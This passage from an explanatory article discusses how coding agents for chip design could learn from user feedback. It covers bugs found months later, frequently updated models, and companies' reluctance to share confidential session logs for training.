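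Many bugs also appear long after the feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but a wrong timing assumption might go unnoticed until signoff, months later. If the company had kept a record linking the fault to the script, it could then change the script's label from good to bad. But a model updated every five hours would change more than 400 times in three months, so the correction would concern an answer from a very different policy. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result, though that would help only with faults users can see.

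### Who gets to see the logs

Researchers mostly study logs that developers have chosen to make public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, taken from chat histories published on GitHub and from developers who agreed to share theirs. A chip company's sessions would contain unreleased designs, so they are unlikely to appear in such a collection.

A company that lets an outside developer train on its logs has to send them to that developer. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes gathering experience on the user's side and updating the model on the developer's server, without any annotations. NVIDIA gave the security of its design data as one reason for training its own model. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, claims that companies object fiercely to others training on their data, though one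 comment is weak evidence of what companies in general think.

Small models can avoid transferring data by training on the user's own device, which is part of why Kongsilp studies them. Written preferences like PRELUDE's can also stay inside the company, although a description such as "always check the new memory controller at 0.6 volts" would itself be confidential. A larger company could train on its own servers, but it would then have feedback only from its own engineers, perhaps only 20 of whom use the tool.
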